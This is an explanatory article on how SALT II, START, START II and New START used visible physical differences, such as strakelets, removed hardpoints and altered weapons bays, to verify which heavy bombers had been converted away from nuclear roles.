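# Functionally related observable differences and the conversion of heavy bombers

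## Why arms control had to tell one bomber from another by sight

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible, mission-related feature that shows an aircraft cannot perform a given mission. For example, a bomber without the fittings that hold a missile cannot launch one, and an observer can see that they are missing without trusting the owner's word. The term comes from SALT II, the second treaty of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. Two later agreements, START (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) and New START, changed the wording and added inspections but still let a state take a bomber off its nuclear count by physically altering it and letting the other side see the change. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on either arsenal (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges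 ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The idea also bears on a newer problem, which is whether autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, carry any physical sign that an outsider could check.

The same bomber can carry nuclear bombs one week and conventional bombs the next, but the negotiators wanted to limit mainly the nuclear role. Arms control used functionally related observable differences because bombers in the two roles look alike from orbit, and satellite images cannot show which weapons a government intends to load.

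The United States had more at stake than the Soviet Union because bombers accounted for a larger share of its strategic warheads. At the start of 1990, they accounted for 5,146 of 13,292 American warheads, nearly two in five, compared with 1,240 of 11,006 Soviet warheads, about one in nine. These figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study Congress commissioned while START was still under negotiation.

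### What makes a bomber "heavy"

A heavy bomber is a long-range bomber that a strategic arms treaty names or defines as subject to its limits. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on the *Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, identified heavy bombers mostly by name. It listed the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types. It also covered future types that could do the same job as well or better, and any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres.

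By 1991 START had a general test for heavy bombers. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, a bomber was heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kilograms of weapons. It was also heavy if it was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), which fly to the target on their own wings after release. If one aircraft met either condition, every aircraft of its type counted as heavy.

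Range is hard to judge from outside, so the drafters added a cruder test based on an aircraft's area as seen from directly overhead. Any bomber above 310 square metres, roughly the size of the Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, counted as heavy unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it had neither the range nor the cruise missiles of a heavy bomber. The rules for converted bombers also use visible features in place of ones that cannot be seen, and put the burden of proof on the owner.

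An aircraft that qualifies as a heavy bomber by range remains one whatever weapons it carries, so two more terms are needed to classify heavy bombers by the weapons they can deliver. A nuclear-capable bomber is equipped to deliver nuclear weapons and can usually deliver conventional ones as well. A conventional-only bomber has been modified so that it can deliver only non-nuclear weapons. The hard part of verification is telling the two apart.

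### Why missiles in silos were easier

Negotiators mostly avoided this problem with intercontinental ballistic missiles. In the SALT years these missiles sat in large, fixed silos, which the Office of Technology Assessment judged to be reasonable indicators of the missiles inside, so analysts counted the silos. Ballistic missile submarines were too large to hide, and their launch tubes could be counted in place of their missiles. The difficulty with mobile missiles on trucks and trains was finding them.

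Ballistic missiles could have posed the same problem as bombers, because they too can carry conventional warheads. The American negotiators of START deliberately closed that loophole. As the *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains, deployed missiles counted whatever they carried, so inspectors did not need to determine whether a missile was nuclear.

Neither government wanted the same rule for bombers, which would have counted every B-52 for as long as it could fly. START's ceiling of 1,600 covered missiles and bombers together, so a state that kept 100 bombers for purely conventional work would have used 100 places, about 6 per cent of its allowance, on aircraft with no nuclear role. The United States wanted to exclude its formerly nuclear bombers, and the Soviet Union wanted to exclude the tankers and reconnaissance aircraft it had built on bomber airframes.

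The Office of Technology Assessment listed the wish for this kind of flexibility among the things that make monitoring harder. It explained that some American bombers would carry nuclear cruise missiles, some would carry only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles, and some would carry no nuclear weapons. The other side would have to tell the three groups apart and notice if many aircraft moved from one group to another. Both governments accepted this difficulty because they valued the flexibility.

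### What satellites show and what inspectors add

National technical means are a state's own systems for monitoring another state from outside its territory. The phrase first appeared in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to *Verification* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985). Photographic satellites are the best-known example, but the term also covers radars, aircraft with sensors, and antennas that pick up signals from missile tests. States would run these systems with or without a treaty because they supply ordinary intelligence, as *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) points out.

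SALT II depended entirely on satellites and other national technical means for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and the treaty banned shelters over missile silos that would impede verification. But it did not require changes to existing construction, conversion or overhaul practices, so a state that already did such work indoors could presumably continue.

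Satellites are very good for counting bombers because bombers are hard to hide. A B-1B is about 150 feet long with a wingspan of about 136 feet, and it needs a large assembly hall, a long runway and guarded bases. Satellites can also show some of what an aircraft carries. In 1989 the Soviet Colonel General Alexander Maksimov told the military newspaper *Red Star* that space photographs resolved details of 20 to 30 centimetres, enough to tell whether a B-1 had missiles. Even if he was right, a photograph of a bomber without missiles does not show whether the crew could load some the next day.

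The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the hardware that determines whether a bomber can carry cruise missiles may not be readily visible to national technical means, so some form of inspection on the ground seemed desirable. It also warned that if air forces deployed long-range cruise missiles with conventional warheads, they could substitute nuclear ones, and even a clear picture of a missile on a wing would do little to show which kind it carried.

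On-site inspection puts people or sensors inside the other country, through team visits, permanent posts outside factory gates, or instruments that record what passes. Unlike a satellite, an inspector can look into a bomb bay, stand under a wing and compare the aircraft with its declared description. Inspectors can also watch a crew destroy or convert a weapon, which gives stronger evidence than inspecting only the result.

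Inspectors see an aircraft only on the day of their visit, and only where the treaty lets them go. Unlike satellite observation, inspection also depends on the host's continued consent. Russia suspended New START inspections during the war in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026). The Office of Technology Assessment could not find a way to calculate how many inspections a given level of confidence requires, except in narrow cases such as the sampling of deployed missiles.

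Inspections also put secrets at risk and cost money, as Office of Technology Assessment staff noted. Foreign inspectors may learn things at a base or factory that have nothing to do with the treaty, and most of the money goes toward preventing that. Inspections under the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, were costing one American agency about $40 million a year. Preparing sites for START inspectors might cost a few hundred million dollars if there were tens of sites, and tens of billions if there were many hundreds.

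No combination of these methods yields certainty, and American governments did not require it. By the standard the Congressional Research Service describes, a treaty was effectively verifiable if the United States was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A bomber conversion could therefore be reversible, as long as reversing it would take long enough, or be visible enough, for the other side to notice and react.

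### Four questions for any difference

Whether a physical difference between two weapons is any use to a treaty depends on the answers to four questions.

- Can it be seen, and by whom? A satellite, an inspector at arm's length and the owner's own mechanic see very different things.
- Is it tied to the capability, or is it only a label? Some differences remove an ability. Others merely announce that the owner has given it up.
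- How hard is it to undo? The measure is time, cost and how conspicuous the work would be.
- What secrets does checking it expose? A state may refuse a good test because the tester would learn too much.

The answers can conflict. Suppose a state owns two identical bombers. Each carries nuclear cruise missiles under its wings on removable pylons, which bolt onto fixed attachment points called hardpoints. The state wants both aircraft removed from its nuclear count. The ground crew paint a metre-wide white stripe along the top of one bomber's fuselage. They cut the hardpoints out of the other bomber's wings and plate over the holes.

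The stripe is much easier to see than the missing hardpoints. At the resolution Maksimov claimed, any passing satellite would detect it. The hardpoints would have been on the underside of the wing, which an overhead camera may not show, so the other side would probably need someone standing beneath the aircraft to check.

Altering a bomber's structure is better evidence of what it can do than painting stripes on it. The striped bomber can do everything it did before, so the stripes are only a promise about how it will be used. The altered bomber has nowhere to hang a missile, but if its bomb bay is intact, it may still be able to drop nuclear bombs. The alteration could then satisfy a treaty that limits cruise missile carriers, but not one that limits all nuclear bombers.

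A crew can remove the stripe with solvent in an afternoon. They could also paint the same stripe on any other bomber and so confuse the count in the opposite direction. Because the hardpoints were cut off, replacing them would require structural work on the wing, with parts and specialist labour, probably at a depot where the aircraft would sit for some time. If the crew had merely unbolted the pylons and stored them, the aircraft would look much the same from below the wing and could quickly return to its old role.

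The stripe is also better for secrecy, because a satellite photograph is enough to check it. Confirming that the hardpoints are missing means letting a foreign officer walk up to a working bomber. The owner could limit what the officer learns by covering the rest of the aircraft. START's plan for counting warheads used a similar method. Inspectors would look into an open submarine launch tube while a close-fitting shell covered the warheads, so that they could count the shapes without seeing the designs.

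The paint does well on visibility and secrecy but fails on the two points that make a difference meaningful. A stripe would still help satellites track an aircraft once inspectors have confirmed that its hardpoints were cut, and START's drafters required an external mark where the functional change was hidden inside the aircraft.

A bomber's location can also serve as a label, and negotiators considered using it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that separate bases for different kinds of bomber would make monitoring easier and short-notice inspections more useful. But an owner could break out of the limits by flying conventional bombers to a nuclear base and converting them there. The Office thought the temptation to do this was small, because START already allowed bombers to carry many more weapons than it counted against them. The risk would matter much more under a treaty that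 counted bomber weapons strictly.

### Chronology

- 18 June 1979: signature of SALT II
- 1991: signature of START
- 1993: signature of START II
- 8 April 2010: signature of New START
- 5 February 2011: New START enters into force
- 5 February 2026: New START expires

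## The SALT II rule and the aircraft it was written for

The negotiators of SALT II accepted a recognition mark alone on some bombers but required a functional difference on others. This rule is in the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II, paragraph 3, one of the interpretive notes that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna along with the treaty.

### How one converted bomber could change the count for all

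The Fourth Agreed Statement starts from the premise that every bomber of a listed type is a heavy bomber, whatever its mission. Similarly, once the US Air Force equipped one B-52 for long-range cruise missiles, every B-52 would count as a cruise missile carrier unless an observer could tell the equipped and unequipped aircraft apart. The General Accounting Office's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter to the Secretary of Defense, interprets the rule this way.

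The reading mattered because SALT II set lower limits within its overall limit. Each side could have a total of 2,400 strategic missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from the start of 1981. Within that total, each side could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs (several warheads that can each strike a different target) and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles combined. At most 1,200 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. A state with 1,200 such missiles could therefore have 120 cruise missile bombers, and had to give up one missile for each additional bomber.

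So a B-52 could count toward the 2,250 only, or toward the 1,320 as well, or, if it had changed enough, toward neither.

### The clauses

Clause (a) excluded an aircraft of a heavy bomber type from the count entirely if it had functionally related observable differences which indicated that it "cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber". The differences had to be verifiable by national technical means, so a feature that only a mechanic could find would not qualify. Either side could also take "cooperative measures" to help the other's satellites, presumably including leaving an altered aircraft parked in the open.

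The negotiators did not define the mission of a heavy bomber. The article and its notes do not distinguish nuclear from conventional bombing, and "bombers" meant aircraft of types built to be equipped for bombs or missiles. A B-52 refitted to drop only conventional bombs would have had a weak claim under clause (a), because it would still have flown long distances and dropped bombs. An aircraft that carried fuel had a much stronger claim.

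Clause (b) governs the 1,320 ceiling and sets two standards. The general rule applies the functional test of clause (a) to the job of carrying cruise missiles. The exception covers the four bomber types the treaty named. For these, aircraft without cruise missiles only had to be "distinguishable on the basis of externally observable differences" from aircraft with them, and the differences did not have to affect what the aircraft could do.

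The text gives no reason for the easier standard, but two are fairly plain. First, less was at stake, because an ordinary B-52 remained a heavy bomber under the 2,250 ceiling however it looked, and misidentifying one changed only the inner count. Second, much of what turned a B-52 into a missile carrier was navigation and computing equipment inside the fuselage, where satellites couldn't see it. Designers could plan a visible difference into a future bomber from the start, but for aircraft already in service it was cheaper to add a recognition mark.

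The mark's weakness was that it depended on the owner's honesty. If the Air Force had equipped an unmarked B-52 for cruise missiles, the missing mark would have misled Soviet analysts. To discover the conversion, they would have had to detect the missiles themselves, on the aircraft or on their way to it.

The concession also seems to have applied in only one direction. Under Article VI, a bomber that became a cruise missile carrier stayed in the count until its owner converted it back, using procedures that the two sides had yet to agree on. Those procedures had to rest on functionally related observable differences. An unmodified B-52 needed only to look different from a carrier, but the owner of a former carrier would have had to show that the aircraft could no longer serve as one. The stricter requirement makes sense because that owner has already bought the missile equipment and knows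 how to fit it.

Clause (c) repeats the pattern of clause (b) for bombers equipped with air-to-surface ballistic missiles. No aircraft fell under it at the time. A Protocol to the treaty, included in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, barred both sides from testing or deploying such missiles until the end of 1981.

The negotiators also applied the functional standard to test aircraft. Each side could equip up to sixteen aircraft to test long-range cruise missiles or air-to-surface ballistic missiles without counting them under the main ceiling. Most of these had to have functionally related differences from aircraft of the same type that could not launch such missiles. Aircraft used for cruise missile tests before March 1979 had to acquire these differences within six months or stop testing. The negotiators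 required only external differences between short-range and long-range cruise missiles, and between new silos for missiles with MIRVs and silos for missiles without them. The word "functionally" occurs only in the rules on aircraft, where one airframe could serve several purposes.

### Soviet tankers, submarine hunters and reconnaissance aircraft

Soviet tankers had the most immediate need for clause (a). The Soviet Union had converted some of its Myasishchev bombers, which NATO called Bison, to refuel other aircraft in flight. Under the type rule, they were still heavy bombers. In a note to the Fourth Agreed Statement, the Soviet government committed to giving the 31 Myasishchev aircraft in use as tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

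The note does not specify the differences. Removing the bomb doors and plating over the opening would have met the definition, since an aircraft cannot drop bombs through a closed belly. Because SALT II never entered into force, the six-month period never began.

American critics had already raised the tankers as a way around the limits. In *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington, John Behuncik warned that the Soviet Union could enlarge its bomber force by reconfiguring Bison tankers. He put their number at 45 to 50, well above the treaty's 31, but his figure rested on press reports and may have included aircraft that the two governments left out. The Soviet undertaking covered only 31 aircraft, so any other Bison would have counted as a bomber unless it met clause (a) by itself.

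The Tupolev-142 is an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, and a strict reading of the type rule might have covered it. The two governments instead agreed that Tupolev-142s "in their current configuration" were a separate type, and that the Fourth Agreed Statement did not apply to them. The Soviet navy did not have to alter any of them and could improve their ability to hunt submarines, though the agreement set no precedent for future cases.

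This solution was cheap, but it required more work from American analysts than clause (a) would have. They would have had to keep checking that the Soviet navy was not equipping the aircraft to serve as bombers, with no agreed feature to look for.

No note mentions reconnaissance aircraft. A Tupolev-95 that carried cameras in place of bombs would therefore have fallen under the general rule and counted as a heavy bomber, unless the Soviet Union could point to a visible feature that ruled out bombing.

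### Strakelets on the B-52G

Under the easier standard, the United States chose small structures called "strakelets" to distinguish B-52Gs converted to carry cruise missiles from B-52s that the Air Force had not yet converted. The GAO letter describes them as aerodynamic fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. Because strakelets change the aircraft's outline as seen from above, satellites could see them much more easily than anything under the wing.

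The Air Force planned to convert 172 B-52Gs to carry cruise missiles until October 1981, when it cut the number to 105. The other 67 were to remain ordinary strategic bombers and take over the conventional role of the older B-52Ds. Without a visible difference from the converted aircraft, those 67 would have counted toward the 1,320 ceiling as if they carried cruise missiles. If the United States had wanted to fill the ceiling, it would have had to give up 67 missiles with MIRVs to fit them in.

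The Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with cruise missiles from 1982 on, according to the aviation history site AirVectors, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Retirement for B-52G* gives a figure of about ninety. Each carried twelve missiles, six under each wing. The B-52H later carried eight more in its bomb bay, for a total of twenty, the most that SALT II allowed on any existing type of bomber.

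Besides serving as a label, a strakelet housed enlarged air inlets that supplied more cooling air to the B-52G's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles. This gave it some connection with the mission, but it fell short of the functional standard because lacking strakelets did not make a B-52 unable to launch a missile. Air Force engineers confirmed that the B-52H did not need strakelets for cooling, although every B-52H was to carry cruise missiles.

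Even so, the Air Force planned to fit them to all 96 B-52Hs at a cost of $35 million, or about $365,000 an aircraft. GAO's auditors doubted that this was necessary. The B-52H's larger turbofan engines already set it apart from other B-52s, and Soviet negotiators had recognised the difference in the talks leading to SALT II. The Air Force also meant to convert every B-52H, so nobody would need to tell one from another. The auditors recommended waiting until the Secretary of Defense was satisfied that the work was needed, and suggested that a special marking might be enough if the treaty required anything.

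Their argument follows the logic of clause (b). If the mark has no function, any mark an observer can see is enough, and the cheapest is best. The Air Force returned to external marks when it put fins on the B-52H under New START.

The United States had not ratified SALT II, but in 1982 the Air Force still gave compliance with the treaty as its reason for spending money on the strakelets.

### The Backfire and its refuelling probe

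The Tupolev-22M, or Backfire, caused the longest argument of any Soviet bomber, but the treaty did not list it. It had two engines and wings that could swing back for supersonic flight, and it weighed about 270,000 pounds at take-off, nearly two-thirds as much as the B-1. Soviet negotiators held that it was a medium bomber, for use against Europe and at sea. If the Americans had made them list it, every Backfire would have counted toward the ceiling, including those of the Soviet navy.

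*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 2012) traces the dispute within the American government over whether to count the Backfire. Croker, an Air Force colonel, wrote it at a State Department seminar in 1979–80, long before it appeared online. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, consistently recommended counting the bomber because it could reach the United States. Senator Henry Jackson, an influential critic of the talks, wanted about 50 counted, arguing that they could at least fly a one-way mission.

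Behuncik, presenting the critics' case, argued that a Backfire could take off from the Soviet Union, strike American targets and land in a third country such as Cuba. He said the Soviet Union could hardly object to measuring range this way, because its negotiators knew that American B-52s were also to land abroad after an attack, in places such as Turkey or Iran. Published photographs of the Backfire showed a probe above the nose for taking on fuel in flight, and the production model had longer wings and smaller landing-gear housings than the prototype. Behuncik thought these changes suggested that the designers wanted more range. The Soviet Union was also reportedly developing a new tanker, and he thought that enough tankers would make any dispute about the Backfire's own range irrelevant.

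Officials on the other side of the debate conceded the Backfire's range but disputed its importance. Several American agencies and aircraft companies studied the aircraft over some years and found that it had a marginal intercontinental capability on a one-way, high-altitude flight. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated a substantially shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did. Soviet commanders were assigning the aircraft in roughly equal numbers to the navy and to bomber units facing Europe and Asia, which fitted the Soviet description of its role. Staff in the Pentagon's own arms control office came to call it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

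State Department officials cared more about the effect on negotiations than about the Backfire's range. If the bomber counted toward the treaty limit, the Soviet Union would have to scrap other weapons to make room for it, and would almost certainly refuse. It would also renew its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The officials thought the United States would lose far more from this trade than it gained.

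The refuelling probe settled little about the Backfire, for several reasons. A probe looks like a good candidate for a functionally related observable difference, because a bomber without one cannot take on fuel in flight by that method, and a photograph can show whether it is there. The first reason it settled little was that American officials did not want tankers in the negotiations at all, since American strategic bombers depended heavily on them. Their early estimates of the Backfire's range therefore assumed no refuelling, so the probe had no bearing on them.

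The critics' case did not depend on the probe either. A Backfire on a one-way flight needed no tanker, and removing the probe would have left its fuel, wings and engines unchanged. The probe was also a small fitting at the nose, so if Soviet crews had removed every one, they could presumably have stored them and put them back. The Pentagon judged that the Soviet air force could also extend the Backfire's range fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks outside the aircraft or in its weapons bay.

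The probe was mainly useful as a hint about training. Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, and Paul Warnke, his chief arms control official, told senators in November 1977 that American satellites and other national technical means could detect Soviet crews training with Backfires and tankers together. That training would have been better evidence of an intercontinental role than the probe alone. Vance was much less sure that the United States could verify a ban on improving the aircraft's range and payload.

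The two governments had no physical feature to rely on, so they settled on promises. In 1975 Brezhnev had assured President Ford that the Soviet Union would not use the Backfire against the United States, but Ford's officials had considered a spoken assurance inadequate. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev read out a statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft an intercontinental capability and would hold production at the then-current rate. Carter asked him to confirm that the rate was thirty a year, but Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, declined to answer. Brezhnev confirmed the number the next day, after Carter had accused the Soviet side of going back on a settled point.

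Critics thought this a poor substitute for counting the aircraft. Behuncik had argued the year before that limits on production would rest on American estimates, not Soviet data, and Gromyko's silence gave some support to this argument. Officials who defended the bargain replied that thirty was now a firm figure and that the United States could abandon the treaty if Soviet factories exceeded it. The United States also kept the right to build a comparable bomber. But the promise not to extend the aircraft's range was useful only to the extent that the two sides agreed on its meaning. That August, the White House told the Senate that any significant improvement in range or payload would be inconsistent with Brezhnev's statement, but acknowledged that the Soviet side did not accept American interpretations of it.

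### What SALT II left unfinished

SALT II gave later negotiators a workable rule but almost no procedure for applying it. The treaty left the steps for converting a bomber and removing it from the count to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body the two governments had set up in 1972 to handle compliance. No article or note specifies what a crew must cut off, how long the other side may observe the aircraft, or who checks the result.

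It also left open how to treat an aircraft that carries only conventional weapons, the question that later dominated the conversion of American bombers. A version of this question had come up late in the talks. In November 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked whether a Backfire armed with conventional cruise missiles could escape the limits. Croker records that the United States could have little confidence that the missiles were not nuclear. Carter had wanted to leave conventional cruise missiles out of the restrictions, but he gave way. SALT II therefore closed the loophole by defining these missiles by their range, with no exception for conventional warheads.

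The drafters of START wanted to restore the distinction, at least for bombers. They had to define a bomber without nuclear weapons, list the physical changes that would convert a bomber into one, and arrange for inspectors to see those changes. New START's drafters later grouped such recognition marks under the term "distinguishing features". Some of these were inside the aircraft, where the satellites used to verify SALT II could not have detected them.

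## How START and New START defined a converted bomber

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Unlike SALT II, the treaty provided for inspectors, so its drafters could write rules about weapons bays and wing fittings that satellites could not check. They needed this detail because START counted bombers differently according to the weapons they were equipped for, and a country could free part of its allowance by converting bombers from one class to another.

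### START's classes of bomber

The definitions are in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, which sorts heavy bombers into five categories:

- bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, meaning those with a range above 600 kilometres
- bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons, meaning nuclear bombs and shorter-range nuclear missiles
- bombers equipped only for non-nuclear weapons, the class that this account calls conventional-only
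- test bombers
- training bombers

A tanker, reconnaissance aircraft or jamming aircraft on a bomber airframe fell outside all five classes. It counted as a "former heavy bomber" if it carried no bombs or air-to-surface missiles and met the treaty's physical requirements for conversion. This class covered the Soviet tankers, which had needed a special note in SALT II, and reconnaissance aircraft, which the SALT II notes did not cover.

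START counted only the two nuclear categories of heavy bomber as deployed. A bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons therefore no longer counted toward either of the treaty's main limits, 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads.

The annex reserved the conventional-only class for "non-modern" bombers, meaning types that had first reached an air base more than ten years earlier. The American B-1B, which the Air Force first based in 1985, could not qualify until 1995. The annex gives no reason for the delay, but the delay would have stopped a state from building new bombers, declaring them conventional and holding them in reserve to arm with nuclear weapons later. START also limited each side to about 75 bombers in the conventional role, though the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) gives the limit as 76.

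### What "distinguishable" meant

START kept SALT II's type rule for cruise missile carriers. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* exempted aircraft that lacked cruise missile equipment and were "distinguishable" from the rest of their type. Each country also had to keep the classes within each type distinguishable, except for test bombers.

Under START, two aircraft were distinguishable on the basis of "the totality of functional and external differences" that the other side could observe. SALT II had applied the functional and external standards to separate cases, but START's drafters asked observers to weigh both kinds of difference together. An inspector would judge a bomber with modified hardpoints and a new fairing on both changes combined, and neither change had to be sufficient by itself.

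The definition also gave priority to satellites and other national technical means. If their results might be inconclusive, differences that inspectors could see during a visit counted as well. The inspecting side decided whether its own satellite evidence was good enough, so an owner could not refuse a visit on the grounds that its bombers already looked different from space.

The definition did not specify how large a difference had to be. START addressed this partly through distinguishability exhibitions, at which each side displayed its bombers so that the other side's inspectors could learn how the classes differed. On later visits, the inspectors could compare the aircraft with those they had seen at the exhibitions.

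START also used distinguishability to decide how to treat conventional cruise missiles, all of which SALT II had counted. Any long-range type first flight-tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear. A type first tested later did not, if it carried no nuclear warhead and was distinguishable from the missiles that did. This gave designers of new conventional missiles a reason to make them look different from nuclear ones.

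### The physical work

START's rules for altering an aircraft are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (the Conversion or Elimination Protocol), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. It provides for three levels of conversion, each removing more than the last.

At the lightest level of conversion, a bomber could no longer carry long-range nuclear ALCMs but could still carry other nuclear weapons. The owner had to modify every weapons bay equipped for these missiles so that it could not carry them, and remove or modify the "external attachment joints", START's term for hardpoints, to the same end. This covered both the joints that held missiles directly and those that held pylons, so removing the pylons alone did not satisfy the rule.

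To make the bomber conventional-only, the owner had to make every bay and joint equipped for nuclear weapons of any kind incapable of carrying them. To convert it into a trainer or a former heavy bomber, the owner had to make the bays and joints incapable of carrying any air-to-surface weapon, including conventional ones.

The Protocol specifies the result of a conversion but lets the owner choose the method, including which racks, bolts or cables to remove. This is a problem for conventional-only bombers, because a fitting strong enough for a large conventional bomb can probably bear the weight of a nuclear one. The difference has to lie in the shape of the fitting or in the connections the weapon needs, and reasonable people can disagree about when a joint can no longer carry a nuclear weapon. In May 1996, nearly five years after START was signed, the delegations to its compliance commission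 were still coordinating statements on bomber attachment joints.

Once the conversion work was finished, the owner could not fly the aircraft. It had to move the aircraft directly to a viewing site at the conversion facility and notify the other side, which then had 20 days from the aircraft's arrival to inspect it. The ban on flying presumably kept the owner from taking the aircraft elsewhere to undo the work before the other side could see it. After an inspection, the team leader and an escort from the host country confirmed the visit in a written report. The bomber changed category when the inspection ended or, if there was no inspection, when the 20 days ran out. The inspectors could not veto the change.

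A conversion that increased a bomber's capability took effect much sooner. If an owner equipped an ordinary nuclear bomber for long-range nuclear ALCMs, the aircraft counted as a carrier as soon as it first left the building where the work took place. A reduction in capability counted only after the other side had had time to examine it.

### What START counted

How much a conversion lowered the warhead count depended on the class of bomber. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs counted as ten warheads each, and any beyond 150 counted as the number of missiles they were actually equipped to carry. The corresponding Soviet figures were 180 bombers and eight warheads. A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

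START counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, although a B-52H could carry twenty of the missiles. Converting one of these aircraft to an ordinary nuclear bomber would have removed nine warheads from the count but no delivery vehicles. Making it conventional-only would have removed ten warheads and one delivery vehicle. Making an ordinary nuclear bomber conventional-only would have removed one of each.

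### START II and reorientation

START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993, ended START's generous counting of bomber weapons. It limited each side to 3,500 warheads and counted each bomber as carrying the number of nuclear weapons for which its type or variant was actually equipped. A hypothetical fleet of 100 bombers, each equipped for sixteen bombs, would have counted as 100 of the 6,000 warheads allowed under START, but as 1,600 of the 3,500 allowed under START II.

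The negotiators needed a way to verify the new number, and one of the treaty's protocols, listed in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1993), dealt only with exhibitions and inspections of heavy bombers. Each side had to exhibit one bomber of every type and variant within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to hold another exhibition if it changed the number of weapons the aircraft was equipped for. The United States therefore had to let Russian inspectors look into the weapons bays of the B-2 stealth bomber, which START had not allowed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that the Air Force could cover other parts of the aircraft to protect their design.

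Under strict counting, bombers with a nuclear capability but no nuclear role still used up room under the treaty limits. START II therefore let each side "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without altering their weapons bays or hardpoints. This option was in addition to START's right of conversion and was open only to bombers that START did not count as carriers of long-range nuclear ALCMs.

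Instead of physically changing reoriented bombers, the owner accepted restrictions on where they were based and what their crews did. The bombers had to use separate bases, at least 100 kilometres from any storage site for bombers' nuclear weapons. They could not take part in nuclear missions or exercises, and their crews could not train for them. Inspectors could visit the bases. If the owner reoriented only some bombers of a type, those aircraft had to differ from the nuclear ones in a way observable by national technical means.

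That difference only marked the bomber as reoriented, since it could still carry everything it had carried before. The separate bases were a stronger safeguard. To arm the aircraft, the owner would have had to bring weapons to the bombers or fly the bombers to the weapons, and either movement might attract notice. The owner could openly reverse the reorientation once, on 90 days' notice. Reorientation cost less than a START conversion and exposed less of the aircraft, but it gave the other side much less protection against a sudden reversal.

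START also barred nuclear and conventional bombers from sharing a base, which limited what an owner could gain by converting part of a fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* describes a proposal to keep 61 nuclear B-52s, declare eight cruise missiles on each, and use the other 14 only for conventional weapons. The nuclear aircraft would have counted as 488 warheads, compared with 1,500 if all 75 had counted at their full load of twenty. The 14 conventional bombers would have needed a separate base.

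START II never took effect, and no state ever reoriented a bomber under its terms. The United States Senate approved it in January 1996, but Russia's parliament approved it only in 2000, on the condition that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty remained in force. When the United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

### New START's procedure

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, returned to physical conversion. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls its conversion and elimination provisions "far less demanding" than those of the original START. New START needed fewer classes of bomber because it counted every deployed nuclear bomber the same, whether it carried cruise missiles or bombs. The important distinction was between bombers equipped for nuclear weapons and those equipped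 for non-nuclear ones.

The owner chose its own method of conversion and notified the other side of it. The owner then altered the bomber's weapons bays and external attachment points so that the aircraft could no longer deliver nuclear weapons.

The owner exhibited only the first converted aircraft of each type. Inspectors from the other side could examine it, compare it with the description they had received and ask questions. Later aircraft followed the same pattern, and the other side could check them during the treaty's ordinary inspections. Each side could make up to eighteen of these inspections a year across all the other's missiles, submarines and bombers. Questions the inspectors could not settle on the spot went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled the treaty's day-to-day problems.

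The inspectors worked from declared distinguishing features, the treaty's term for the features by which they could recognise a bomber's type or version. For heavy bombers these fell into categories according to where the observer had to look:

- Externally observable features show on the outside of the aircraft from some distance. A fin or fairing is the obvious kind, and a satellite may be able to see it.
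- Underwing and fuselage features are on the lower surfaces, such as the attachment points for pylons. An inspector usually has to stand beneath the aircraft.
- Weapons bay features are inside the bomb bay, where inspectors can see them only if the owner opens the doors.

The easiest feature to see may be only a label, like the strakelets on the B-52G, so inspectors used the features together. An external mark let them sort aircraft quickly at a base, and checking underneath and inside gave them some evidence that the mark was accurate.

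START gave the other side a chance to examine every converted bomber before its category changed. New START relied more heavily on an exhibition of the first one. The exhibition was good evidence that the conversion method worked, since inspectors knew what to look for and had time to look. It was weaker evidence about later aircraft, which the owner might have converted carelessly or not at all, and later inspections checked only a sample of them. The risk was modest for a small fleet of large aircraft at a few known bases, because a state caught with one sham conversion would have put its whole programme in doubt.

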